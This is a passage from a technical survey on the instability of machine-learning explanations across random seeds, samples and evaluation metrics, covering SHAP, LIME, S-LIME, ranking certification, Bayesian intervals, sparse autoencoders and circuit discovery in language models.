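*Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) used a crossed design to study how seeds affect a model's performance, combining every seed for the initial weights with every seed for the order of the training data. Fixing either seed reduced the standard deviation only slightly. By the law of total variance, neither seed explained much of the variance by itself, so most of it probably came from particular combinations of the two.

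*Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) found something similar when it crossed the initial weights and data orders of ten pretraining seeds. A seed's original score correlated at only −0.12 with the average score of its initial weights under other data orders, and at 0.02 with the average score of its data order under other initial weights. Each combination was run once, so some of the apparent interaction between initial weights and data order may be other noise.

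Pecher, Srba and Bielikova (2024), in *On Sensitivity of Learning with Limited Labelled Data*, vary one random factor while holding the others fixed, repeat this for many settings of the others, and average the resulting standard deviations. Earlier studies had suggested that language models are consistently sensitive to the order of the examples in a prompt. Pecher and colleagues found that this sensitivity was not consistent, and they attribute the earlier conclusion to a failure to account for interactions between factors. They used ten values of the factor under study and 20 or 100 settings of the others, which would take a long time with a slow explainer.

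### Two seeds on four datasets

Hwang and colleagues used a model seed to control training and model selection, and an explainer seed to control the choice of background rows. They made five runs with different explainer seeds on a fixed model, then varied the model seed with the explainer seed fixed. Each run used 100 background rows, as SHAP's documentation often does. They tested five types of model on four tabular datasets.

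The table gives results for one of these models, a neural network called FT-Transformer, with randomly drawn background rows. Each percentage is a share of all pairs of runs on the same person.

| Dataset | Rows | Features | Different top three | Different leading feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 988 | 16 | 28% | 4.4% |
| Diabetes | 392 | 8 | 30% | 5.9% |
| Census income | 45,960 | 8 | 24% | not reported |
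| Give Me Some Credit | 45,000 | 10 | 49% | 42.9% |

In Give Me Some Credit, the dataset of 45,000 borrowers discussed earlier, the leading feature changed at least once in five runs for 68 percent of the borrowers tested.

Hwang and colleagues judged the size of these disagreements against two random reference models. For magnitudes, they used a Dirichlet distribution, which randomly divides a fixed total T among d features. The expected squared distance between two such random explanations is

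2T²/(κ + 1) · ( 1 − ρ²/r − (1 − ρ)²/(d − r) )

Here r is the number of dominant features, ρ is their average share of the total, and κ controls how closely each draw follows the average division. They set T to 0.4 and r to a third of the number of features, rounded down. They tried values of ρ from 0.6 to 0.8 and of κ from 5 to 15, and used the square root of the lowest result as the threshold. Almost no pair of runs exceeded it on any dataset.

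That result is weaker evidence of stability than it seems. With ten features, the formula gives a threshold of about 0.125. To reach it, one feature's attribution would have to change by about 12.5 percentage points, or several features' attributions by a comparable amount overall. The total of 0.4 is also the same for every person. Only 6.7 percent of the people in Give Me Some Credit defaulted, so many predictions, and probably the attributions, are much smaller than 0.4.

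For rankings, Hwang and colleagues used a Mallows model as the reference, drawing two random rankings around the same central ranking. The probability of a ranking is proportional to qˢ, where s is the number of feature pairs whose order differs from the central ranking. They tried values of q from 0.3 to 0.5 and again used the lowest average distance as the threshold. For the top three features in the German credit dataset, the threshold was a Jaccard distance (one minus the Jaccard index) of 0.298.

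If two lists of three features differ at all, their Jaccard distance is at least 0.5. Any change in the top three therefore exceeds the threshold, so the percentages in the table count how often the list changed. The threshold is almost never exceeded for magnitudes but is exceeded 24 to 49 percent of the time for the top three, partly because it is lenient for magnitudes and strict for the top three. The figures for the leading feature are more convincing because they do not depend on a threshold.

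KernelSHAP's budget covered every coalition in the three datasets with eight or ten features, so the changes between explainer seeds must have come almost entirely from the background rows. Even on Give Me Some Credit, where the runs disagreed most, each run was close to exact for the background rows it used.

For German credit, the budget of 1,024 covered only a small fraction of the coalitions. Hwang and colleagues report that the software's seed setting did not control all the coalition sampling here, so they could not attribute the variation to the background rows alone. When they used the full training set as background in every run, the top three still differed in about 9 to 13 percent of pairs for two neural networks, presumably because of coalition sampling. On the diabetes data, the full background reduced the disagreement to practically zero.

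On the two small datasets, changing the model seed caused more disagreement than changing the explainer seed, except for some models. On the two large datasets, the explainer seed caused more. A likely reason is that models trained on few rows differ more from one another. The fixed number of background rows probably also contributes. On the diabetes data, 100 rows are almost a third of the training set, so different samples overlap enough to cut the variance of a background average by about a third. On the large datasets, the overlap is negligible.

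Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that their design was not fully crossed and do not claim to have measured each source's share of the variance. Each comparison varied one seed and held the other at a single value, which could mislead as in the invented example. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) also varied the two seeds separately, with five model seeds and five explainer seeds on data from online courses. Changing the model seed affected the feature importances much more than changing the explainer seed, which had almost no effect on two courses.

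### The size and choice of the background

In the linear example, the variance from the background is inversely proportional to the number of rows. Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022) tested this in *An empirical study of the effect of background data size*, using a small neural network that predicted deaths in intensive care. They drew 100 different backgrounds at each size and used a version of SHAP for neural networks that does not sample coalitions. The variance of the attribution for age, summed over patients, fell from 153 with 100 rows to 22 with 500 and 11 with 1,000. Across variables, ten times as many rows reduced the variance by a median factor of 13, with a range of 5 to 23.

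Yuan and colleagues also ranked the variables by their total absolute attributions over 13,476 patients. They split each ranking into quarters and compared the variables in each quarter between runs. The average Jaccard index rose from 0.87 with 100 background rows to 0.92 with 1,000. A stricter score, for whether neighbouring variables kept their order, rose from 0.43 to 0.64. The variables in the middle of the ranking were the least stable. Averaging over thousands of patients did not remove the variation between runs, because all the patients in a run shared the same background.

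Hwang and colleagues found that 49 percent of run pairs on the Give Me Some Credit dataset had different top-three lists with 100 rows, compared with 19 percent with 1,600. One run over the 9,000 test cases with 100 rows took about 24 hours on one graphics processor. Computing time grows in proportion to the number of rows, so a run with 1,600 would take about 16 days.

Choosing the rows more carefully helps only sometimes. Compress Then Explain selects a small set of rows that resembles the full dataset. Compared with random rows, this reduced the share of run pairs with different leading features from 42.9 to 32.0 percent on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, but slightly increased it on the German credit and diabetes datasets.

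The K-means summary mentioned earlier changes the attributions being estimated. K-means groups similar rows into clusters and replaces each cluster with its centre, and the SHAP software then rounds each feature of the centre to a value that occurs in the data. Different seeds tend to produce similar centres, so the runs agree. For a linear model, centres weighted by cluster size give almost the right attributions, because they preserve each feature's average.

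For a nonlinear model, the prediction at a cluster's centre may differ from the average prediction over the cluster. For example, nine borrowers in a cluster might have no late payments and the tenth might have ten. If a model predicts a 5 percent risk of default for fewer than three late payments and a 60 percent risk otherwise, the average prediction is 10.5 percent. The cluster's centre has one late payment, so the prediction there is 5 percent. This error recurs in every run that produces the same cluster, while random rows would give results scattered around 10.5 percent.

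On Give Me Some Credit, explanations with K-means backgrounds were on average three to eight times as far from the full-data explanation as those with random rows. With K-means backgrounds, the top three features differed from the full-data top three in 78 to 90 percent of comparisons, depending on the model. For some of the neural networks, the predictions implied by the two sets of explanations also differed, so the background may not have been the only thing that changed. The implied predictions did not differ for the decision tree, so the earlier comparison of K-means with random rows is fair for that model.

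### Explanations across training seeds

*Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (2021) proves that models with identical predictions can have arbitrarily different gradients, the slopes that many explainers for neural networks use as attributions. A predicted class depends only on which side of a boundary the input falls, not on how steeply the model's score changes there. *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed* (2019), a study of text classifiers, found that an average of 40 to 60 percent of the most important units differed between training seeds.

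For *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models* (2024), researchers trained CamemBERT, a French language model, 200 times on the same 8,000 news texts, changing only the seed. To compare models of similar quality, they kept 100 whose accuracies did not differ significantly. Bogaert, Descampe and Standaert used the same approach in *Consolidating Explanation Stability Metrics* and explained only texts that all 100 models classified alike. Their explainer, layer-wise relevance propagation, passes a relevance score back through the network to the words and makes no random draws, so all the variation came from training.

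For one text of about 50 words, Bogaert and colleagues kept the seven most relevant words from each model's explanation. The 100 explanations contained ten different words in total when training had changed only the final classification layer, but most of the words in the text when it had changed the whole network.

The stability of explanations across retrained models also depends on the task. Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, trained models to distinguish sentences containing "John" from sentences containing "James". Their measure of stability, the correlation between each model's explanation and the average explanation of the other models, was almost perfect. They then replaced "James" with random words, so that only the absence of "John" identified the second class, which an explainer that scores only the words present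 cannot show. The models could still learn the task perfectly, but the correlation for that class fell to about 0.7.

Some methods for explaining language models must first be trained. A sparse autoencoder, for example, is a network that rewrites a language model's internal activity as a combination of a few learned features, which researchers then try to interpret. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, kept the language model and data fixed and changed only the autoencoder's random seed. When they trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features on one layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30 percent of the features were shared between seeds.

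Autoencoders trained with different seeds may still capture much of the same information. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that the features that reappeared across seeds carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the model's activity and preserve its predictions. The unstable features had little individual effect, but together they described similar structure, divided differently in each autoencoder. Matching features one by one can therefore make two autoencoders look more different than they are.

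### Circuits from resampled inputs

A circuit is meant to explain a language model's behaviour over a class of inputs, so the search for one depends on which inputs researchers choose. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) measured how much this choice matters in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*.

A circuit search gives each connection in the network a causal score. For a connection e, an input x and an altered input x′, the score is

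S = Y(x, Mₑ(x′)) − Y(x, Mₑ(x))

Here Mₑ is the signal passing through the connection and Y measures the model's output. The researchers run the model on x, replace this one signal with the signal from x′, and record the change in output as the connection's score. They average each connection's scores over a dataset and keep the most important connections as the circuit. The dataset is a sample, so each average estimates the connection's average score over all inputs of that kind.

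A connection's exact score is fixed for a given pair of inputs but varies between pairs. In GPT-2 small, its standard deviation across pairs was often about half its mean. Exact scores take a lot of computation, so researchers usually approximate them by multiplying the change in the signal by the output's gradient. The standard deviation of these approximate scores often exceeded their mean. Repeating the approximation on the same inputs would not reduce this variation, because it gives the same score each time.

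An average can be reliable despite large differences between inputs. If the standard deviation equals the mean, the average over 100 independent inputs has a standard error of 10 percent of the mean. The selection step may be a bigger problem because small errors can decide near-ties, as in LIME's Lasso selection.

To test the whole search, Méloux and colleagues made 100 bootstrap datasets for each task by drawing inputs with replacement from the original dataset, and searched for a circuit with each. They used approximate scores throughout. The three tasks were identifying the indirect object of a sentence, naming a year later than a given one, and making a verb agree with its subject. The table shows the average Jaccard index between the connections in two circuits.

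| Task | GPT-2 small | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Later year | not reported | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| Verb agreement | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.69 |

The overall average was 0.56, or 0.50 without the circuit that had a perfect score. That score is not very informative, because the circuit apparently contained only one connection under the standard settings. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its index averages at least 0.8 over 100 or more bootstrap datasets, and no other circuit in the table meets that standard. The overlap is still far above chance, since GPT-2 small alone has 32,491 possible connections.

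Newly generated datasets gave a higher average index of 0.79, and paraphrased prompts gave 0.80. New inputs are unlikely to change the circuits less than resampling the old ones does, so the datasets probably differed in other ways too. On the indirect-object task, the circuits for Llama-3.2-1B disagreed with the full model on 66 percent of inputs in the bootstrap test but on only 15 percent with newly generated data.

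Méloux and colleagues calculated exact scores only for GPT-2 small because of the computation required. They did not repeat the bootstrap searches with exact scores, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement better scores would remove. A larger dataset would reduce the variation from sampling inputs, even with approximate scores, but it would not remove any systematic error in the approximation.

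Changing the settings of the search can also change what it estimates. For Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on the later-year task, one configuration averaged the scores and replaced each signal with its mean, which produced a circuit of 28 connections. Another used the median score and replaced each signal with one from an altered input, which produced a circuit of 10. The two circuits shared about three connections, but their error rates were 19 and 20 percent.

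## Choosing the number of samples, the number of runs and the seeds

An analyst with a fixed number of model queries can use them in one long run or several short ones. With LIME and 10,000 queries, a coefficient from a single run has a variance of V/10,000, where V depends on the model, the instance and the settings. A run of 1,000 queries has ten times that variance, but averaging ten such runs brings it back to V/10,000. The two plans are therefore about equally precise, provided the short runs are large enough for the variance to be inversely proportional to the number of queries.

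In the two-feature example, the difference between the coefficients has a standard deviation of 0.007 under both plans, and its true value is 0.05. But only the ten short runs show how much the explanation varies, because the long run returns just one set of coefficients.

A single long run can be less biased than the average of several short ones. A least-squares coefficient fitted to n samples has a small bias, roughly proportional to 1/n, and averaging ten short runs does not remove it. This bias is usually tiny compared with the noise, but LIME's ridge penalty can make it large. If the closeness weights average 0.02 and each feature is present half the time, the default penalty shrinks coefficients by about 17 percent with 1,000 perturbations and by 2 percent with 10,000. A true coefficient of 12 points would then average 10 over the short runs and about 11.8 over long ones. *OptiLIME*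 recommends dropping the penalty because a deterministic model's outputs contain no noise for it to smooth out.

An analyst who saves the 10,000 perturbations and their outputs can estimate the explanation's noise without extra queries. One surrogate fitted to all 10,000 gives the explanation, and ten more, each fitted to a separate batch of 1,000, show the spread. Dividing the standard deviation across the ten batch fits by √10 estimates the noise in the full fit. Covert and Lee's convergence check for KernelSHAP uses batches in the same way.

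With KernelSHAP, one long run is clearly better if it can cover every coalition, because two runs of half the size would still have coalition noise. Several complete runs are better when most of the noise comes from the choice of background rows, because that noise can't be measured from batches that share the same rows. Suppose the background rows contribute a variance of 3 and coalition sampling contributes 1. Sampling ten times as many coalitions with the same rows would reduce the total variance from 4 to 3.1. Averaging ten complete runs, each with newly drawn rows, would take the same amount of compute and reduce it to 0.4.

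### Averaging lists of features

Coefficients are easy to average if every run includes every feature, but harder to average if each run selects only some of them. If LIME keeps two features when it explains the linear model from Zhou and colleagues, x₁ + 0.75x₂ + 0.7x₃, then x₂ will be in about 80 percent of the explanations and x₃ in 20 percent. An analyst who counts a missing feature as zero gets averages of about 0.60 and 0.14, which makes two nearly equal features look very different. Averaging only over the runs that selected each feature gives roughly the right coefficients, but the averaged explanation then has three features when the user asked for two.

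Counting votes can produce a list that no run returned. Suppose four runs each select two features: savings and age; loan amount and duration; savings and housing; loan amount and employment. Savings and loan amount win with two votes each, but no run selected both. This can happen when two features substitute for each other.

It is safer to pool the perturbations, or average every feature's coefficient across the runs, and select features once at the end. If two features are almost tied, either one can still be selected.

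### The S-LIME test

At each step of the Lasso selection, S-LIME compares how strongly the top two candidate features correlate with the residual. Their correlations, ĉ₁ for the leader and ĉ₂ for the runner-up, are averages over n perturbations, so for large n their difference is approximately normal with variance v/n. Here v is the variance across perturbations of the residual times the difference between the two features.

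S-LIME then estimates the chance that a new sample of the same size would reverse the order. The new difference would have its own sampling noise, and the observed difference is noisy too, so the variance doubles:

p = Φ( −(ĉ₁ − ĉ₂) / √(2v/n) )

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If p is below a chosen level α, S-LIME accepts the leader and moves on to the next feature. Otherwise it calculates a larger sample size,

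n′ = n · (Z_α / Z_p)²

where Z_α is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α. It draws perturbations up to that number and restarts the selection. If n′ is above a cap, S-LIME uses the cap and finishes without further tests.

In the three-feature model, v is about 3.2 when the Lasso chooses between x₂ and x₃, and the true difference is 0.05. If a sample of 1,000 shows exactly that difference, p is about 27 percent. With α at 5 percent, S-LIME would then need about 7,000 perturbations. If the coefficient of x₃ were 0.745 instead of 0.7, it would need about 700,000. No sample is large enough to separate exactly tied features, so the method caps the number of perturbations.

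Zhou and colleagues tested S-LIME on the breast-cancer case described earlier, with a cap of 10,000 perturbations. The average Jaccard index rose from 0.61 with LIME to 1.0 with S-LIME for the top feature, and from 0.59 to 0.85 for the top five. The remaining disagreement was over fifth place, where two features were nearly tied. Over 50 breast-cancer cases, the index for the top five rose only from 0.80 to 0.84. On the sepsis data, with a cap of 100,000 perturbations, the same index rose from 0.34 to 0.99.

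LIME had only 1,000 perturbations in these comparisons, while S-LIME could use 10 or 100 times as many. Much of the improvement may therefore come from the larger samples, and ordinary LIME might have done as well on the sepsis data with 100,000 perturbations. S-LIME's test has the advantage of stopping early on easy cases. A comparison at the same average number of queries would show how much this helps.

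### Certifying the top features

S-LIME estimates whether another run would give the same result. Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, test whether the observed order matches the order of the target quantities. They assume that the estimated attributions are unbiased, approximately normal and independent, with known variances.

To certify that feature i outranks feature j, their test usually requires

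(φᵢ − φⱼ) / √(σᵢ² + σⱼ²) > Z_{α/2}

where σᵢ and σⱼ are the standard errors. The threshold uses α/2 because the analyst chooses the leader after seeing the results. If two features are tied, one of them will come out ahead by chance, and a one-sided test at level α would wrongly certify it about twice as often as intended.

One procedure certifies an ordered ranking. It tests the top feature against every lower one, then the second against every feature below it, and stops at the first failure. Another certifies only the set of the top K features by testing each member against every feature outside the set. Neither needs a correction for the number of comparisons, because a feature is certified only if it passes every test, and additional tests make a false certificate less likely.

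In the five-run loan example, savings averages 20 points and loan duration 12. The difference is 5.1 times its standard error of 1.6, which is enough to certify savings as first with α at 5 percent. Duration averages one point more than credit history, but that difference is only 0.7 times its standard error of 1.4. This is too low to certify duration as second, so the certified ranking stops after savings.

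Credit history is in the top three, and the rest of the set depends mainly on whether duration outranks loan amount. The attributions of these two features tend to move in opposite directions, so using the differences within each run gives a ratio of 1.33, too low to certify the set with α at 10 percent. Treating their errors as independent would raise the ratio to 1.76, which would be enough. Five runs are also too few to treat the variances as known.

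Goldwasser and Hooker tested the procedures on neural networks trained on five datasets, with 30 inputs from each and 50 runs per input. KernelSHAP's attributions are correlated because they come from the same coalitions, but its error rate did not exceed α on any input. The procedures often certified only a few ranks. On German credit, with α at 5 percent, there were more than a quarter of the inputs for which the procedure could not certify even the top feature. With α at 20 percent, the median input had two certified ranks.

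An analyst can't keep adding samples until a certificate appears, because each extra test is another chance of a false positive. Goldwasser and Hooker offer two solutions. StableSHAP estimates each feature's Shapley value from separate samples. When a comparison between two features fails, it discards their samples, calculates how many should be enough, and draws new ones. SPRT-SHAP keeps all its KernelSHAP samples but uses a stricter test based on a likelihood ratio. With their settings and α at 10 percent, the gap between two features' estimates usually has to exceed about 2.35 standard errors instead of 1.64.

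The proof for SPRT-SHAP seems incomplete because it relies on a classical guarantee for two hypotheses fixed in advance, but the method estimates one of them from the data. The measured error rates are better evidence. For the order of the top two features, SPRT-SHAP's highest error rate on any input was 4 percent, even with α at 20 percent. However, it could reliably certify the order of the top five in only one of ten settings.

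StableSHAP certified the top five features on all five datasets. Its maximum error rate was 10 percent when α was 10 percent and 20 percent when α was 20 percent. These results include only inputs that it could certify in at least 90 percent of runs, so they provide little evidence about harder ones. On census data, ordinary sampling with the same total number of samples had higher error rates than StableSHAP, and they often exceeded α. For one person, StableSHAP gave marital status only the initial 100 samples because that feature led by a wide margin.

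Goldwasser and Hooker also adapted S-LIME. The original compares only the top two candidate features at each step, and its error limit α applies to each selection rather than to the whole list. They run each test at α/(2K), where K is the number of features selected, so an overall limit of 10 percent for five features becomes 1 percent per test. The maximum error rate was 8 percent or lower, but on two of the datasets the method did not reliably certify five features within 100,000 perturbations.

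### Bayesian intervals from one run

An analyst can also estimate uncertainty from a single run. *Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (2020) introduced BayesLIME and BayesSHAP, which return a credible interval for each attribution. The interval's width helps the analyst decide how many more perturbations to draw. In a seminar, Slack (2022) showed two different LIME explanations of the same instance, one from 200 perturbations and one from 2,000. LIME's usual output doesn't show that the second is more precise, but credible intervals would.

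These methods treat the surrogate's coefficients as unknown quantities with a probability distribution. They start with a prior, which describes what is known before sampling, and update it with the perturbations. In the version by Zhao and colleagues, BayLIME, a surrogate with one feature has the estimate

(λμ₀ + kb) / (λ + k), with variance 1/(λ + k)

Here μ₀ is the prior's value for the coefficient, λ is the prior's precision, b is LIME's estimate from the new sample, and k is that sample's precision. More perturbations increase k, so the combined estimate depends less on the prior.

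Suppose LIME's estimates scatter around the correct value of 20 points with a standard deviation of 2, and each is combined with an equally precise prior centered on 10. The combined estimates then scatter around 15 with a standard deviation of only 1. A typical 95 percent interval runs from 12.2 to 17.8, which excludes the correct value. With ten times as many perturbations, the average combined estimate would be 19.1.

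A prior that adds no information does not make LIME more consistent. In 200 repeated explanations, Zhao and colleagues could not distinguish BayLIME with such a prior from ordinary LIME. With an informative prior, agreement between runs sometimes fell at first as the sample grew, because noisy new estimates replaced a prior that was the same in every run. Agreement rose again once the sample was large enough to give consistent estimates without the prior.

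Good priors help most when the number of perturbations is small. Zhao and colleagues took priors from Grad-CAM, an explainer that uses an image network's internal gradients. With about 100 to 400 perturbations, the combined explanations were more faithful than those of LIME, SHAP or Grad-CAM alone. Their lead over LIME shrank as the number of perturbations grew. On their image network, LIME could process at most about 100 perturbations in 20 seconds.

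The intervals describe how precisely one sample of perturbations determines the surrogate's coefficients. They do not account for the choice of kernel width, a shared set of background rows, or the gap between the surrogate and the black-box model.

The intervals can be too narrow even for sampling noise. The formula assumes that outputs with low closeness weights are noisier, but a low weight means that the perturbation is less relevant. In the earlier example with five patches and a kernel width of 1, 1,000 perturbations had an effective sample size of 380. If the residuals were about equally large at every distance, the interval should be 1.6 times as wide as the one the formula gives. An analyst can check this by repeating the run on a few instances and comparing the spread with the intervals.

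### Planned samples and deterministic explainers

Some methods choose the perturbations more carefully instead of drawing more. *Green LIME* (Stadler, Müller and Harman, 2025) uses optimal experimental design, a branch of statistics for choosing where to take a limited number of measurements. Its criterion minimises the determinant of the coefficients' error matrix, which makes the region of plausible coefficients as small as possible. The calculation needs only the candidate inputs and their closeness weights, so it uses no model queries.

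With one feature, the best design has two points, one on each side of the instance. Querying a deterministic model twice at the same point gives no new information, so Green LIME adds small random shifts to each point. Some randomness remains, but the perturbations stay in a much smaller region than LIME's.

Stadler and colleagues tested this on a one-feature polynomial, explaining 11 points 100 times each, using ten samples per explanation. Green LIME's average error was lower at ten of the points, by between almost zero and 21 percent. At the remaining point, on the boundary of the data, its error was 35 percent higher. The test is small, and the kernel widths came from the *OptiLIME* procedure, which runs LIME many times. Stadler and colleagues acknowledge that this search would be inappropriate for a model that takes a lot of computation to query.

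*OptiLIME* keeps the random sampling and adjusts the kernel width. A wider kernel reduces the noise but usually lowers the surrogate's R², so the user sets a required R², such as 0.9, and the method searches for the widest kernel that achieves it. In a test on a mortality risk model, the searches to explain two people's predictions took 123 and 147 seconds on a laptop, with about 40 widths tried in each.

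The search doesn't reduce the noise at any particular width. Because R² also varies between samples, a different seed can lead to a different width, which changes the quantity being estimated. One of the two people had a narrower kernel and lower stability, probably because the model was less linear around that person. Lowering the required R² would make that explanation more stable but less local.

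DLIME removes the randomness by using hierarchical clustering to choose the training rows for the surrogate. Zhou and colleagues point out that it needs access to the training data and that the size of the dataset affects the quality of the clusters. DLIME gives the same explanation every time it runs on the same training data, but a different sample of training rows would give a different one. Rerunning DLIME cannot reveal this variation, but an analyst could estimate it by resampling the rows and repeating the clustering.

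### Fixing the seed

Fixing the seed makes an explanation reproducible, as long as the seed controls all the random draws, but it doesn't make the explanation more accurate. In the two-feature example with 100 perturbations, 24 percent of seeds put the features in the wrong order, and fixing one of those seeds gives the wrong order every time.

Fixing the seed also hides the noise, because a developer who reruns the explainer with the same seed gets a perfect stability score however large the noise is. If the software uses the same seed for every instance, the errors may not be independent across instances. Two images with the same number of patches would get the same patterns of missing patches, so a chance imbalance in those patterns would affect both explanations. Averaging over many images would then cancel less of the noise.

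Fixing the seed also lets someone choose a favourable one. A lender who prefers the wrong order in the example can try ten seeds and has a 94 percent chance that at least one produces it. If the lender publishes that seed, anyone who checks the explanation will reproduce it. With 1,000 perturbations per run, the chance of finding such a seed in ten tries falls to about 12 percent, so larger samples give some protection.

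An analyst can prevent this by committing to a list of seeds before seeing any explanations, using all of them, and reporting the average and the spread. If only one official explanation is needed, the seed could come from something the lender does not control, such as a number chosen by the auditor.

### The cost for language models

Repeated runs take little compute for a small tabular model but can be expensive for a commercial language model. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) use 1,000 perturbations per explanation in *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*, so explaining 50 examples with GPT-4o takes 50,000 queries, which they estimate costs more than $100. Ten runs per example would take 500,000 queries and cost more than $1,000.

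One solution is to explain a cheaper proxy model instead. On a sample of inputs, the proxy's explanations must be at least 90 percent as faithful to the expensive model as explanations computed from that model directly. Faithfulness is how often the surrogate fitted for an explanation predicts the expensive model's output on perturbed inputs. For each new input, the method uses the proxy only if both models give the same answer, and otherwise explains the expensive model directly.

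Liu and colleagues report an average cost saving of 90.5 percent for GPT-4o across LIME and KernelSHAP on three tasks. This figure matches their results if running proxies on the user's own hardware counts as free. With the best proxy at commercial prices, the average saving is about 87 percent, ranging from 79 percent on multiple-choice questions to 93 percent on open-ended ones.

The screening test checks its confidence interval after each new input and stops when the result is clear, so it has the repeated-testing problem that Goldwasser and Hooker describe. The problem seems to have done little harm here, since on average 98.9 percent of approved proxies met the standard.

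Two surrogates can predict the same outputs with different coefficients, so high faithfulness scores do not guarantee that their attributions agree. A prompt-shortening test gives more direct evidence that the proxy's rankings are useful. The researchers removed the least important examples from GPT-4o's prompts until its performance fell below 90 percent of the original. On chemistry questions, they could remove 41 percent of the examples using a proxy's explanations, 49 percent using GPT-4o's own, and 29 percent at random.

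A proxy lets an analyst buy more samples for the same money, but more samples do not remove the difference between the two models. Suppose one run on the expensive model gives an attribution with a variance of 10, and the proxy costs a tenth as much per query. If the proxy is equally noisy, the average of ten proxy runs has a variance of about 1. The proxy then has a smaller expected squared error only if its target quantity is within 3 points of the expensive model's. Liu and colleagues also treat both models as deterministic. A language model that samples its answers adds noise that the explainer's seed does not control, so repeating a query with the same perturbation can return a different output.

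## Evaluation scores that are themselves random

An analyst who has averaged enough runs to get a precise explanation still has to check whether it is good. Faithfulness scores are meant to measure this, but many depend on random masks, random weights or randomly chosen example texts, so the same explanation can get a different score each time someone evaluates it.

### Random masks

Faithfulness correlation, which Bhatt, Weller and Moura introduced in 2020, tests whether attributions predict what happens when features disappear. The evaluator removes a random subset of features of a fixed size, records how far the model's output drops, and adds up the attributions of the removed features. After doing this for many subsets S, the evaluator calculates

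FC = corr( Σᵢ∈S aᵢ , f(x) − f(x without S) )

where aᵢ is the attribution of feature i. A score of 1 means that the attributions predict the drops perfectly, up to a change of scale.

The subset size can greatly affect the faithfulness correlation. Suppose a credit model adds 10 points if an applicant has savings or a guarantor, and nothing extra for having both. It adds 2 points for long employment and ignores age. For an applicant with savings, a guarantor and long employment, the Shapley values are 5 for savings, 5 for the guarantor, 2 for long employment and 0 for age. The table shows the faithfulness correlation of this explanation, calculated over every subset of each size.

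| Features removed at a time | Faithfulness correlation |
|---|---|
| 1 | −0.27 |
| 2 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 0.98 |

Removing savings alone changes nothing because the guarantor is still there, and the reverse is also true, so the two features with the largest attributions cause no drop when removed individually. Once subsets are large enough to include both, the attributions predict the drops well. Drawing more subsets will not reconcile these scores, because the scores at each subset size measure something different.

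With hundreds of features, the evaluator can try only a sample of the subsets. If the sums and the drops are roughly normal, a correlation of ρ estimated from n subsets has a standard error of about (1 − ρ²)/√n. For a correlation of 0.3 and 100 subsets, that is 0.09. If two explanations of the same instance have true scores of 0.30 and 0.35, and the evaluator draws separate subsets for each, the worse one will score higher about 35 percent of the time. Averaging over many instances reduces this error if the evaluator draws new subsets for each instance.

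### Random weights

The result of a test that randomises a network's weights depends on which random values the evaluator draws, as in the *GNN-VIEW* check described earlier. In the standard version, the model-parameter randomisation test (MPRT), the evaluator randomises the weights layer by layer and compares the explanations before and after. An explainer that produces much the same picture for the randomised network cannot be describing what the original network learned.

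Noise in the explanations also biases this test. Suppose each pixel's attribution is the sum of a stable part and noise of equal variance. Two explanations with the same stable part but unrelated noise then have a correlation of only 0.5. A noisy explainer therefore seems to respond to the new weights even if its stable part has not changed.

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposed Smooth MPRT to reduce this bias. The method adds random noise to many copies of the input, averages their explanations for each network, and compares the two averages. In the example, 50 copies with independent noise would raise the correlation from 0.5 to 0.98.

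On ImageNet photographs, smoothing made gradient-based explainers' outputs much more similar before and after randomisation, so these explainers looked less faithful than in the original test. The largest gap in similarity between any two explainers narrowed from about 0.38 to 0.34 for one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 for another. The scores changed little beyond 50 copies, the number Hedström and colleagues recommend, but still varied slightly at 300.

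Smooth MPRT averages over noisy inputs but not over random weights. An evaluator who uses 300 noisy copies and one set of random weights gets a precise score for those weights, but must repeat the whole test with other sets to see how much the score depends on the weights. Smoothing also changes the explainer under test, because averaging gradients over noisy copies of an input is itself an explainer, SmoothGrad. A plain gradient explainer therefore gets the score of its smoothed version.

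### Testing the scores with MetaQuantus

Nobody knows the correct explanation for most networks, so nobody can check a faithfulness score against it. Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023) instead check the score's reliability in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*. Their software, MetaQuantus, makes a small change that should not affect the score and a large change that should.

The small change either adds noise of at most 0.001 to each pixel or multiplies each weight by a random number very close to 1, so that the predicted class stays the same. The large change uses much stronger noise, which alters the prediction. After each change, MetaQuantus recomputes the explanations and their scores, and it repeats this five times. It then makes two comparisons for each kind of change:

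- It applies a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks for a systematic shift between paired values, to the scores before and after the change. The p-value should be high for small changes and low for large ones.
- It compares rankings. After a small change, each explainer should keep its rank on each image. After a large change, each explanation should score worse than before.

The meta-consistency score is the average of the four results, and its ideal value is 1. The table shows the ranking results for three scores on ImageNet, first with changed inputs and then with changed weights. Pixel-flipping removes pixels in order of attribution and tracks the output. Complexity measures how spread out an explanation's attributions are.

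| Score | Ranks kept after a small change | Explanations that score worse after a large change |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 34%, 33% | 47%, 55% |
| Pixel-flipping | 71%, 72% | 57%, 86% |
| Complexity | 100%, 100% | 23%, 12% |

The experiment compared three explainers, so random rankings would keep a third of the ranks, and faithfulness correlation did no better. On a single image, it therefore gave essentially no repeatable information about which explainer was best. An average over many images could still reveal a small, consistent difference.

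The rankings changed when MetaQuantus altered the image and the network, but they might have changed just as much without those alterations. Faithfulness correlation draws new masks each time it is computed, and GradientSHAP, one of the three explainers, also samples. Rerunning the scores with nothing altered would show how much of the disagreement is sampling noise.

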